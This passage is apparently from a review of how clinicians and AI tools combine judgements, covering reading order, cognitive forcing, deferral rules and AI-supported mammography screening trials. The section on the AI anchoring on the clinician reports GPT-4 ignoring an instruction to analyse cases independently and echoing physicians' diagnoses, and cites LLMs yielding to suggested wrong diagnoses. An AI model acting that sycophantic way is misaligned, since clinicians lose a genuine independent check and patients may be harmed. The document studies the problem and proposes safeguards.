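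Suppose each of the three LLMs gives full confidence to one in five wrong recommendations. If they make these mistakes independently, 0.8% of wrong recommendations get a green light (0.2³). If they always make them on the same cases, 20% do. The true figure for real errors is probably in between, and finding it would require a trial with errors that the LLM made on its own.

A green light on a wrong recommendation could do more harm than no light if it makes clinicians check less carefully. Suppose that 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong and clinicians catch ten of them unaided. With the light, they catch 75% of the wrong recommendations marked red but only 10% of those marked green. If the light is red for 16 of the 20 errors, they catch about 12. If it is red for only ten, they catch eight or nine, fewer than without the light.

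The Lahore researchers planned to compare the effects of different colours, but three planted errors per physician provide few cases of wrong advice shown with a green light. Evidence from other tasks suggests that false reassurance is a risk, especially for less experienced readers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, dental students, general dentists and dental radiologists looked for early tooth decay. AI support made them more confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. Confidence became a poorer guide to accuracy among students and general dentists, while radiologists' confidence still differed more clearly between right and wrong answers.

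*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar difference among 20 residents who judged breast images with an LLM's risk estimates. When the estimate was wrong, early-stage residents gave it a median confidence rating of 3, while advanced residents gave it 1. The advanced residents were also much less likely to follow wrong estimates.

In the mammography study *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence, mostly upward, in 19.2% of readings after seeing the AI's output, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. No group read the images a second time without AI, so some of the increase in confidence may have come from looking again. None of these studies tested a green light, and a light that is red or orange most of the time may have a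 different effect.

### When more information changes little

In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, giving physicians more information about an AI tool did not significantly change their confidence in their decisions or their view of whether the tool improved care. The study randomly varied how much information it gave 420 US physicians about MedAssist, a fictional tool that advised on either prescribing an antidepressant or referring a patient for an ADHD assessment. The extra information did not help physicians with previous experience of AI more than others.

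The clinical context seemed to matter slightly more. Physicians given the prescription case rated their trust in the tool's consistency across patients about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale, and relied more on their own examination. These findings were exploratory and came from many comparisons, so some could be due to chance. Only about 4% of the physicians invited took part, and attitudes may have changed since the survey closed in January 2024.

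The study measured attitudes, so it can't show whether more information improves decisions. A better test would give physicians accurate descriptions of a weak tool and a strong one, then check whether they rely more on the strong one.

### Model cards and labels

A model card is a short document about an AI model, and some developers offer a condensed version that resembles a food nutrition label. A model card for a clinical tool would typically list the intended patients and users, the training data, accuracy in tests, results for different patient groups and known limitations. A hospital deciding whether to buy a chest X-ray tool can learn from the card, for example, that the developers tested the tool only on adults.

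A model card is less useful to a doctor during a shift, because she would have to find it, remember the relevant limitation and notice that it applies to her patient. A brief search found no study that measured how often clinicians read model cards or whether reading them changes their decisions, though such studies may exist.

Huang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that reading about a system is enough. In one part of their experiment, physicians saw both a dipstick result and an AI result. Some were told that the AI had already used the dipstick result, a fact that a model card might include. If the AI had used it well, the dipstick result added no further information. But these physicians changed their estimates almost exactly as much as those told that the two results were independent. Huang and colleagues suggest either combining all the signals into one result or designing AI tools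 to provide only information that physicians don't already have. Both would spare physicians a calculation they do badly, though a single combined result would also make it harder to see what it was based on.

Clinicians and patients may also want different information from what developers and regulators choose to publish. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, propose asking them in six workshops, a method they tried at Geneva University Hospitals. The panel included health professionals, patients, caregivers, medical students and software developers. Participants first described their concerns in their own words, then ranked possible requirements and rated how much transparency they would need for five uses of AI. They repeated the ratings after a technical briefing, questioned lawyers and finally voted on concrete proposals.

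In the ranking, 84% of the panel considered it essential that people could request human review of an automated decision. Explaining the main factors behind an output, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence were each considered essential by 68%, and information about environmental impact by 4%. Each workshop had 20 to 29 people, so the gap between 84% and 68% is only about four people. The panel also wanted more transparency for riskier uses, rating the level needed at roughly 6.5 out of 10 for a public information tool and more than 7.7 for AI that influences treatment.

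The technical briefing of at most 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and can't do hardly changed these ratings. Participants accepted 79 of 151 proposed solutions without changes, but rejected one that would have recorded the AI's involvement in the patient's prescription or care plan. Bjelogrlic and colleagues present the workshops as a method for other hospitals to adapt and don't claim that Geneva's answers apply elsewhere. They also note that participants' stated preferences may not predict how they would rely on a tool.

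Asking users which failures they can recognise in practice could still improve a label. The Thai radiologists said their tools repeatedly mistook nipple shadows and heart monitor wires for disease. A warning such as "often mistakes nipple shadows for nodules" gives a doctor something to look for when judging a particular spot on an X-ray, which "specificity 90%" does not. The software could display that warning beside the flagged spot, so she wouldn't need to have read the model card.

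## Who judges first, the clinician or the AI

The same advice can affect a clinician differently depending on whether she has already reached a diagnosis. Hospitals have some control over this, because they can often change when an AI tool's output appears without changing the tool.

Three sequences are common. In AI-first use, the clinician reads the AI's answer before working on the case. In clinician-first use, she records her own answer, then sees the AI's as a second opinion and may revise hers. In concurrent use, the case and the AI's output appear together, as when a radiologist opens a scan with suspicious regions already marked. AI-first and concurrent use can be hard to tell apart, because a clinician who is shown the case and the AI's answer together may look at the answer first.

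### Anchoring on the AI or on oneself

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees or thinks of. *Do as AI say* suggests that a physician who receives a diagnosis may look mainly for features that fit it. For example, if she is told that an X-ray shows pneumonia, she may search the lungs for a white patch and find one. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* discusses a proposed remedy of requiring the clinician to make an independent assessment. But a clinician who answers first can also anchor on her own answer and dismiss good advice.

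*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared concurrent and clinician-first use among 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

A red triangle marked every finding to which the AI gave at least 60% confidence. The AI's confidence differs little between findings just above and just below that cut-off, so if radiologists reported those just above it much more often, the triangle is the likely cause. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who answered before seeing it, the figures were 25% and 40%. The first increase is 13 percentage points larger, which roughly measures how much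 more the triangle swayed radiologists who saw it early.

Showing the AI's flags from the start mostly affected how radiologists read non-critical findings. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists agreed in 76% of readings if they saw the flag from the start and in 65% if they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

Overall accuracy was 91% with concurrent use and 90% with the clinician first. This comparison is not very informative because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. On findings where experts usually agree, concurrent use raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong. At those rates, concurrent use would be more accurate overall if the AI were right more than two-thirds of the time, although the 4-point loss is uncertain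 in so small a study.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's flags revised only 5% of the answers that conflicted with them. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, and they rated the AI as less useful.

Other clinicians have been far more willing to revise. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's diagnosis and answered again. When the AI's diagnosis differed from theirs, they accepted it 79% of the time, and 96% of those final answers were correct. Across 1,300 readings, they corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct answer, so contradictory advice can't explain those 33 changes.

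Senior specialists in that study accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, and trainees did so in at least 80%. How firmly clinicians hold to a first answer may depend on how sure they are of it. The ear clinicians had many mistakes to correct, while the veterinary radiologists were doing their everyday work.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made their own diagnosis before consulting an LLM ended up agreeing with it more than physicians who used it throughout. However, the order may not be the reason, because the first group consisted of five specialists and the second of three specialists and three residents.

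### Cognitive forcing and its costs

Asking users for their own answer before showing them the AI's is one form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before accepting advice. Medicine already had versions of it, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, in which doctors pause to reconsider a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

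The 199 participants were recruited online and were not clinicians. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer.

When the AI was wrong, participants shown its suggestion from the start picked the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the three forcing designs. They picked the correct ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the forcing designs and 49% among people working without AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment does not show that having people answer first works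 better than a simple delay.

Forcing did not improve accuracy across all the meals, which was 57% with it and 56% without. If it added 19 points when the AI was wrong but only one overall, it must have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong in fewer than about one case in five. Many clinical tools are wrong less often than that, though the 5-point estimate comes from rounded averages and could be partly chance.

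Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted or liked their version more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that picks a design by user satisfaction could pick the less safe one. On the full task, which included the replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited from forcing when the AI was wrong.

Tests closer to medicine give mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. In the sleep study by Kraft and colleagues, professionals counted sleep disruptions more accurately when the AI checked their finished work than when it helped from the start. But they worked faster with help from the start, and most preferred it.

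Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's output does not always take longer. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups, though individual speeds varied so much that the study could easily have missed a difference. Anchoring on the AI may also do more harm when time is short. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with 28 pathology experts, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

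### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-first and clinician-first use of an LLM. The 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents, had an hour to complete up to six vignettes. The trial used the same vignettes and scoring as the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores.

This time the researchers gave GPT-4 detailed standing instructions to act as a collaborator. In the AI-first group, each physician pasted the vignette into the chat, received five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. They could also ask for a comparison of their reasoning with the AI's.

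In the second-opinion group, physicians first answered using only conventional resources, then pasted the vignette and their answers into GPT-4. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, then set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Physicians could question it further before revising or keeping their answers.

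| Condition | Physicians | Completed cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| AI second | The same 43 | 146 | 82% |
| AI first | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | None | 30 | 87% |

The conventional-resources scores came from the second-opinion group's first answers, not from a separate group. The 7-point gain when AI came second therefore compares physicians with themselves, which removes differences in ability but includes any benefit from a second look at the case. The physicians may also have put less effort into their first answers because they knew they would get another attempt. That can't have mattered much, since physicians without AI had a median score of 74% in the earlier trial.

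The groups were unequal partly because the researchers assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians, not individuals, to one order or the other. More than half of the AI-first group came from one Boston hospital, compared with about a third of the second-opinion group. With so few sessions, the groups may well have differed by chance.

Physicians who used the AI first scored 3.0 percentage points higher overall, after adjustment, than those who used it second (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily miss a 3-point one. The result is compatible with a worthwhile advantage for using the AI first or a small advantage for using it second, so it does not establish that the order is unimportant.

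The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, termed "clinically actionable decisions" in the trial. This part of the answer was worth four marks, so the advantage was about a third of a mark per case. It was one of several secondary results. The analysis also appears to treat cases as independent even though each physician completed several, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

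The second-opinion group recorded their answers before seeing the AI's advice, so the trial can show how often the advice did harm. Actionable scores rose in 52 cases (36%) after the advice and fell in 12 (8%). The gains were also larger, totaling 102 marks against 13 lost. The AI-first group gave no unaided answers, so the trial has no such count for that group.

In the paper, the AI alone scored 87% on average, with a median of 89.5%, which the abstract presumably rounds up to 90%. The average is the figure to compare with the physicians' 85% and 82%. The AI's figures come from 30 of its responses in the AI-first group, five for each vignette. Graders counted the first three next steps it listed as its answer, although nobody had told it to put the best ones first, so its score may be slightly too low.

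A physician who copied the AI would have done well on these vignettes. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order better protects patients when the AI is wrong.

### When the AI anchors on the clinician

The second-opinion group may also have received worse advice. While running the sessions, a researcher noticed that GPT-4 seemed not to be following the instruction to analyse the case independently, so the team examined 58 encounters, 29 from each group.

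In the second-opinion encounters, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. To estimate how much overlap was coincidence, the researchers compared the same physicians' diagnoses with lists that GPT-4 had produced in the AI-first group, without seeing any physician's answer. Only 3% of those lists included all three. For next steps, complete overlap was 52% in the second-opinion encounters and 24% in the comparison with the AI-first group.

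The sample covered only two of the six vignettes, and the researchers looked for the effect after seeing signs of it. They also used another LLM, GPT-4o, to determine which diagnoses matched. But the difference between 48% and 3% is 14 encounters versus one, which is hard to attribute to chance.

An LLM produces its answer from all the text in the conversation, which still includes the physician's diagnoses even if the LLM is told to disregard them. Everett and colleagues also point to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with the user. Other researchers have linked this tendency to training that rewards answers people like.

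Models other than GPT-4 also have this problem. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five LLMs on diagnostic cases, and all five were less accurate when the prompt suggested a wrong diagnosis. When the prompt attributed the wrong diagnosis to a specialist, accuracy across the five fell to 35.5%. Some models resisted the suggestion much better than others. The models' stated confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers, so a clinician could not have used it to spot the errors.

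Letting the doctor's answer influence the AI is a serious flaw in a system meant to provide an independent check, because the AI's agreement is informative only if it could have disagreed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor's diagnosis is right 70% of the time, and an independent AI agrees with 90% of her correct diagnoses and 20% of her wrong ones. When it agrees, the chance that she is right rises to 91%. If the AI has seen her answer and now agrees with 95% of her correct diagnoses and 60% of her wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance to only 79%, though it looks the same on the screen. The AI also challenges only 40% of her errors instead of 80%.

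The remedy is to separate the steps in software. One request sends the AI the patient's data without the doctor's diagnosis and saves the result. A second request then compares the saved result with her diagnosis. This keeps her first diagnosis and the AI's from influencing each other. The check still isn't fully independent, because the AI depends on what she chose to ask the patient and write down.

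### A second opinion on real patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested the clinician-first order with real patients at two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Twenty-one community health workers with three-year diplomas saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker drafted a plan covering diagnosis, tests and treatment, then revised it after receiving feedback from an LLM.

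Neither plan affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently, and later rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia in patients with relevant symptoms.

In response to the LLM's feedback, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care.

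The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans. After the LLM's feedback, that share was 0.9 percentage points lower, which could be due to chance. The share of plans lacking a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points and the share lacking a needed care instruction by 2.2 points, both from around 40%, but the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The feedback had no effect on missing or incorrect diagnoses.

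The laboratory results were mixed too. After feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who turned out not to have malaria, but a greater number of unnecessary tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia. They did not find significantly more disease. For example, the revised plans added 27 anaemia tests, only one of which was positive.

Academic physicians who read the notes without meeting the patients rated the feedback more highly than the treating physicians did. They reviewed 59 patients, whom the researchers had selected because the treating physician saw a high risk of harm or a large difference between the two plans. The academics judged that 63% of plans contained an error before the feedback and 48% after. For the same patients, the treating physicians' figures were 93% and 90%. Much of the disagreement seemed to concern high blood pressure, where the academics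 valued the extra treatment more. They may have judged the long-term risk better, or the treating physicians may have known which patients were unlikely to benefit.

Drafting a plan first did little to help health workers judge an LLM's advice in a study by Abaluck and colleagues, although it should give them something to compare the advice with. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify whether each recommendation would bring the health worker's plan closer to the treating physician's. About 53% would, 35% would move it further away, and the rest were unclear. Based on their counts, health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that moved it away. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, but by that standard the health workers barely distinguished good advice from bad.

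Poor notes explain part of the problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's account of the patient's symptoms instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests moved somewhat closer to the physician's choices, but its other advice hardly changed. The LLM also received the health worker's draft in every case, and the researchers did not test whether this biased its feedback.

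The study had no AI-first group, so it can't show that that order would have worked better. It is also a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The health workers might have chosen differently if they had been treating the patients themselves.

### When each order is defensible

Having the clinician judge first makes most sense when she knows enough to form a useful opinion, a wrong decision could do serious harm, and the AI makes plausible-looking errors. It also lets the hospital see whether the AI's advice is correcting mistakes or causing them. If the AI is meant to give an independent second opinion, it must not receive the clinician's answer first.

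The case for letting the AI judge first is strongest when the tool is clearly more accurate than its users and they can check its output quickly. The results of Everett and colleagues slightly favour this order, but a hospital would also want to know how its clinicians perform on the cases the tool gets wrong. The AI has to go first for warnings such as sepsis alerts, because the alert may be what first makes the clinician consider the diagnosis.

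Concurrent use suits long, repetitive searches in which individual mistakes matter little, such as marking minor findings on an X-ray. The extra accuracy from reading the whole image twice may not justify the added time. For a finding that could lead to surgery, the same software could hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded a judgment.

A required first answer can become a formality. A doctor with a full waiting room may type "viral infection" for every patient with a fever just to reach the AI's answer. She is then as exposed to anchoring as before, and the hospital has a misleading record of what she thought. Asking for a first answer only in high-risk cases, and for one diagnosis instead of a full write-up, would make that less tempting.

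## Rules for combining the two judgements

A hospital can set a rule in advance for how an AI's answer is used. The rule can determine who handles a case, how many people read a scan, or what happens when two readers disagree. Clinicians still make many of the judgements, but they don't decide case by case how much weight the AI's answer gets.

### When a combination can beat both

A rule can do better than both the clinician and the AI only if they make mistakes on different patients and something known at the time indicates whom to believe. In the earlier example of 100 cases, they disagreed on 30, and the AI was right on 20 of those. Always siding with the AI gets 80 cases right, and tossing a coin over each disagreement gets about 75. Suppose that 12 of the disagreements involve patients with metal implants, and that the clinician is right on eight of them. A rule that sides with the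 clinician on those 12 and with the AI on the rest gets 84 right.

The stage of a disease can sometimes indicate whether to rely on the clinician or the AI. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that grades liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the AI model was better at early scarring. A system that used both needed 74% to 92% fewer radiologist assessments.

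A fixed rule can also account for overlap between the radiologist's reading and the AI's. A hospital with a few thousand past cases can count how often each was right when they disagreed, whereas a radiologist can only guess how much the AI's reading repeats her own.

### The deferral rule

Deferral sends some cases to the AI and others to the clinician. The basic rule sends a case to the clinician when:

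AI's expected loss > clinician's expected loss + cost of review

Expected loss is the average harm from errors on cases like this one, with serious errors counting for more. Suppose a missed disease counts as 100 units of loss, a false alarm as 5 and the clinician's time as 1. She detects the disease in 90% of patients who have it and correctly rules it out in 90% of those who don't. The AI estimates each patient's chance of disease and gives whichever answer has the lower expected loss.

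For a patient with a 4% chance of disease, the AI's expected loss is 4 if it clears the patient (0.04 × 100) and 4.8 if it raises the alarm (0.96 × 5), so it would clear the patient. The clinician's expected loss is 0.4 from missed disease (0.04 × 0.1 × 100) and about 0.5 from false alarms (0.96 × 0.1 × 5). Her time brings the total to 1.9, which is less than the AI's 4, so the patient goes to her.

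| Chance of disease | AI's answer | AI's expected loss | Clinician's expected loss plus review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Healthy | 1.0 | 1.6 | AI |
| 4% | Healthy | 4.0 | 1.9 | Clinician |
| 10% | Disease | 4.5 | 2.5 | Clinician |
| 60% | Disease | 2.0 | 7.2 | AI |

With these weights, the clinician sees everyone whose chance of disease is between about 1.7% and 24%. If a missed disease counted for only 5 units, the same as a false alarm, she would see patients with a 30% to 70% chance. A hospital that refers cases only when the AI is close to 50/50 is therefore treating the two errors as equally serious, even if unintentionally.

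The example assumes the clinician is equally good at every kind of case. If the disease is so subtle in the 4% group that she detects only 30% of cases, her total rises to 4.3 and the AI should keep those patients. The AI's probabilities also have to be calibrated. If it reports 1% for patients whose real chance is 4%, the rule leaves them with the AI when they should go to the clinician.

### Learning when to defer

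Software can learn from past cases where to draw these boundaries. *MPD²-Router* (2026) traces the theory to Mozannar and Sontag, who in 2020 treated "defer" as one more answer the software could give, with its own penalty. Early results were modest. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, software that looked for other illnesses in patients' records raised its F1 score from 0.70 to 0.82, but only by passing about half of the patients to people. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are right.

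Google DeepMind (2023) presented CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), which leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and learns the confidence scores at which the AI has been more accurate than clinicians. On past records from a British breast screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false positives than two human readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers. The test used stored answers, so no clinician had to respond to a referral.

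*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI 92.3%. A rule that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was no more accurate than the AI alone. When the rule could also choose a radiologist who saw the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and 38% of cases went to a radiologist.

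The best version of this rule used only the type of finding, such as an enlarged heart, and adding the image did not improve it. It is odd that the simpler rule failed when so little information was enough. Sun and colleagues suspect that the simpler rule had learned accidental patterns in a small dataset. They merged the radiologists into one composite reader because different radiologists had read different images, so the result doesn't show that the rule would suit any particular doctor.

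A referral may also change how well the clinician performs. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that there was little to find. A hospital that sets a deferral rule should therefore measure its clinicians' accuracy on referred cases, since their usual accuracy may be higher.

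### Double reading and arbitration

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, either by a third reader or through group discussion. An AI can take the place of one of the two readers.

Suppose that ten of 1,000 women have cancer. A radiologist and an AI each flag 80% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy women, and their errors are unrelated. On average, both flag 6.4 of the cancers and only one of them flags another 3.2. Both also flag about ten healthy women, and they disagree about another 178. The arbiter therefore has to find about three cancers among 181 disputed mammograms. If she recalls 70% of those cancers and 10% of the healthy women, the programme finds 8.6 cancers and recalls about 28 healthy women. The radiologist alone would have found eight cancers and recalled 99 healthy women.

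The gain depends on how the arbiter handles flags that only the AI raised. If she routinely dismisses them, the programme misses the extra cancers that the AI was meant to detect.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, summarise two studies that combined AI with radiologists' readings. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0 to 9) and recalled 4% fewer women. Ng and colleagues instead added AI as a third reader that could send mammograms to arbitration, and this found additional cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used British records to simulate replacing the second reader with Google's AI, which cut reading time by 32% and raised detection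 by 17.7%. A simulation can't show how arbiters would treat the AI's flags in practice.

### Fewer readings for low-risk mammograms

The strongest evidence for a fixed rule comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, whatever its risk score.

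According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this reduced the screen-reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers. But extra detections don't always benefit patients, because some tumours would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening round. These include cancers that screening missed.

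*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases), a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, and they did rule it out. The fall could easily be due to chance, so they did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but the researchers did not test those differences statistically.

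Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

Random assignment should have put nearly the same number of cancers in each group. Some of the difference may be chance, but many of the extra cancers were probably ones that would otherwise have been found after the two years of follow-up, or never. Early detection helps in the first case and leads to needless treatment in the second. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began and are more often harmless.

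The trial tested the risk score and the marks together, so it can't show which of them found the extra cancers. It does show that a programme can drop many second readings without a large rise in missed cancers, which is important where radiologists are scarce.

### A safety net in German screening

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman.

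The AI sorted mammograms into three groups. It tagged 57% as normal, and radiologists saw that tag from the start. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, radiologists first made their own judgement without seeing the rating. If they judged the mammogram unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious region and prompted them to reconsider. The AI provided no assessment for the rest.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was about the same, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the alerts could account for most of the extra detection.

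PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for mammograms tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Before the correction, the recall rate was higher in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4 in the group without AI), so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends heavily on the statistical model. The model passed several checks, but some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

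Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was in situ. The study has not yet reported interval cancers, so it isn't clear how much the extra detection benefits patients.

In the AI group, radiologists read 154,891 mammograms that the AI had classified as normal, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. That is roughly 95 recalls per cancer, compared with fewer than three for the safety net. If both readings of each mammogram took the average of 39 seconds, radiologists spent about 170 hours reading for each cancer found.

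Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read these mammograms. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and readings would have fallen by 57%. However, the calculation includes only cancers that screening found, and the radiologists knew which mammograms the AI had tagged.

In the control group, where neither radiologist submitted the report through the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI had tagged normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers, but they found 20. The numbers are small and the groups were not random, but knowing that the AI had tagged a mammogram normal may have led some radiologists to look less carefully. If so, more careful reading would have found more than 20 cancers.

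### Pooling diagnoses

When a doctor has to name a disease instead of answering yes or no, a rule can combine several ranked lists of diagnoses. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 vignettes from an online platform where physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. They asked five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most probable diagnoses for each vignette.

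Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then received points from every list it appeared on, equal to the weight of the list's source divided by the diagnosis's rank. LLMs that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases had more weight, and all physicians had the same weight. Suppose an LLM with a weight of 0.6 ranks pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, while a physician with a weight of 0.4 lists only pneumonia. Pulmonary embolism gets 0.6 points and pneumonia gets 0.7 (0.6 ÷ 2 + 0.4), so pneumonia comes first.

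Groups that included both physicians and LLMs were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only LLMs. All five LLMs together did better than 85% of the physicians, yet adding a physician still improved accuracy. When an LLM omitted the correct diagnosis from its list, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time. The pooled answer could include those correct diagnoses because no one had to persuade anyone else.

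UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* notes that the groups were simulated from existing answers. Physicians may also try harder with real patients than on a website. The LLMs date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones probably miss fewer diagnoses, which would leave less for physicians to add. How much physicians still contribute depends on whether they are right on the cases that newer LLMs get wrong, and we can't determine that from this study.

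### The average result of combining people and AI

These successes contrast with most experiments on people working with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

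The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one experiment they discuss, people classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews with the same kind of AI support, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

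Combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose from a set of options, but tended to do better when the task was to create something, such as text or an image. The gain in creative tasks was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Most diagnosis resembles the first kind, while drafting a discharge letter resembles the second. Neither explanations nor confidence values made a detectable difference on average.

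In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis therefore provides good evidence that people who make the final decision often fail to make full use of an AI that performs better than they do, but almost no evidence about fixed rules.

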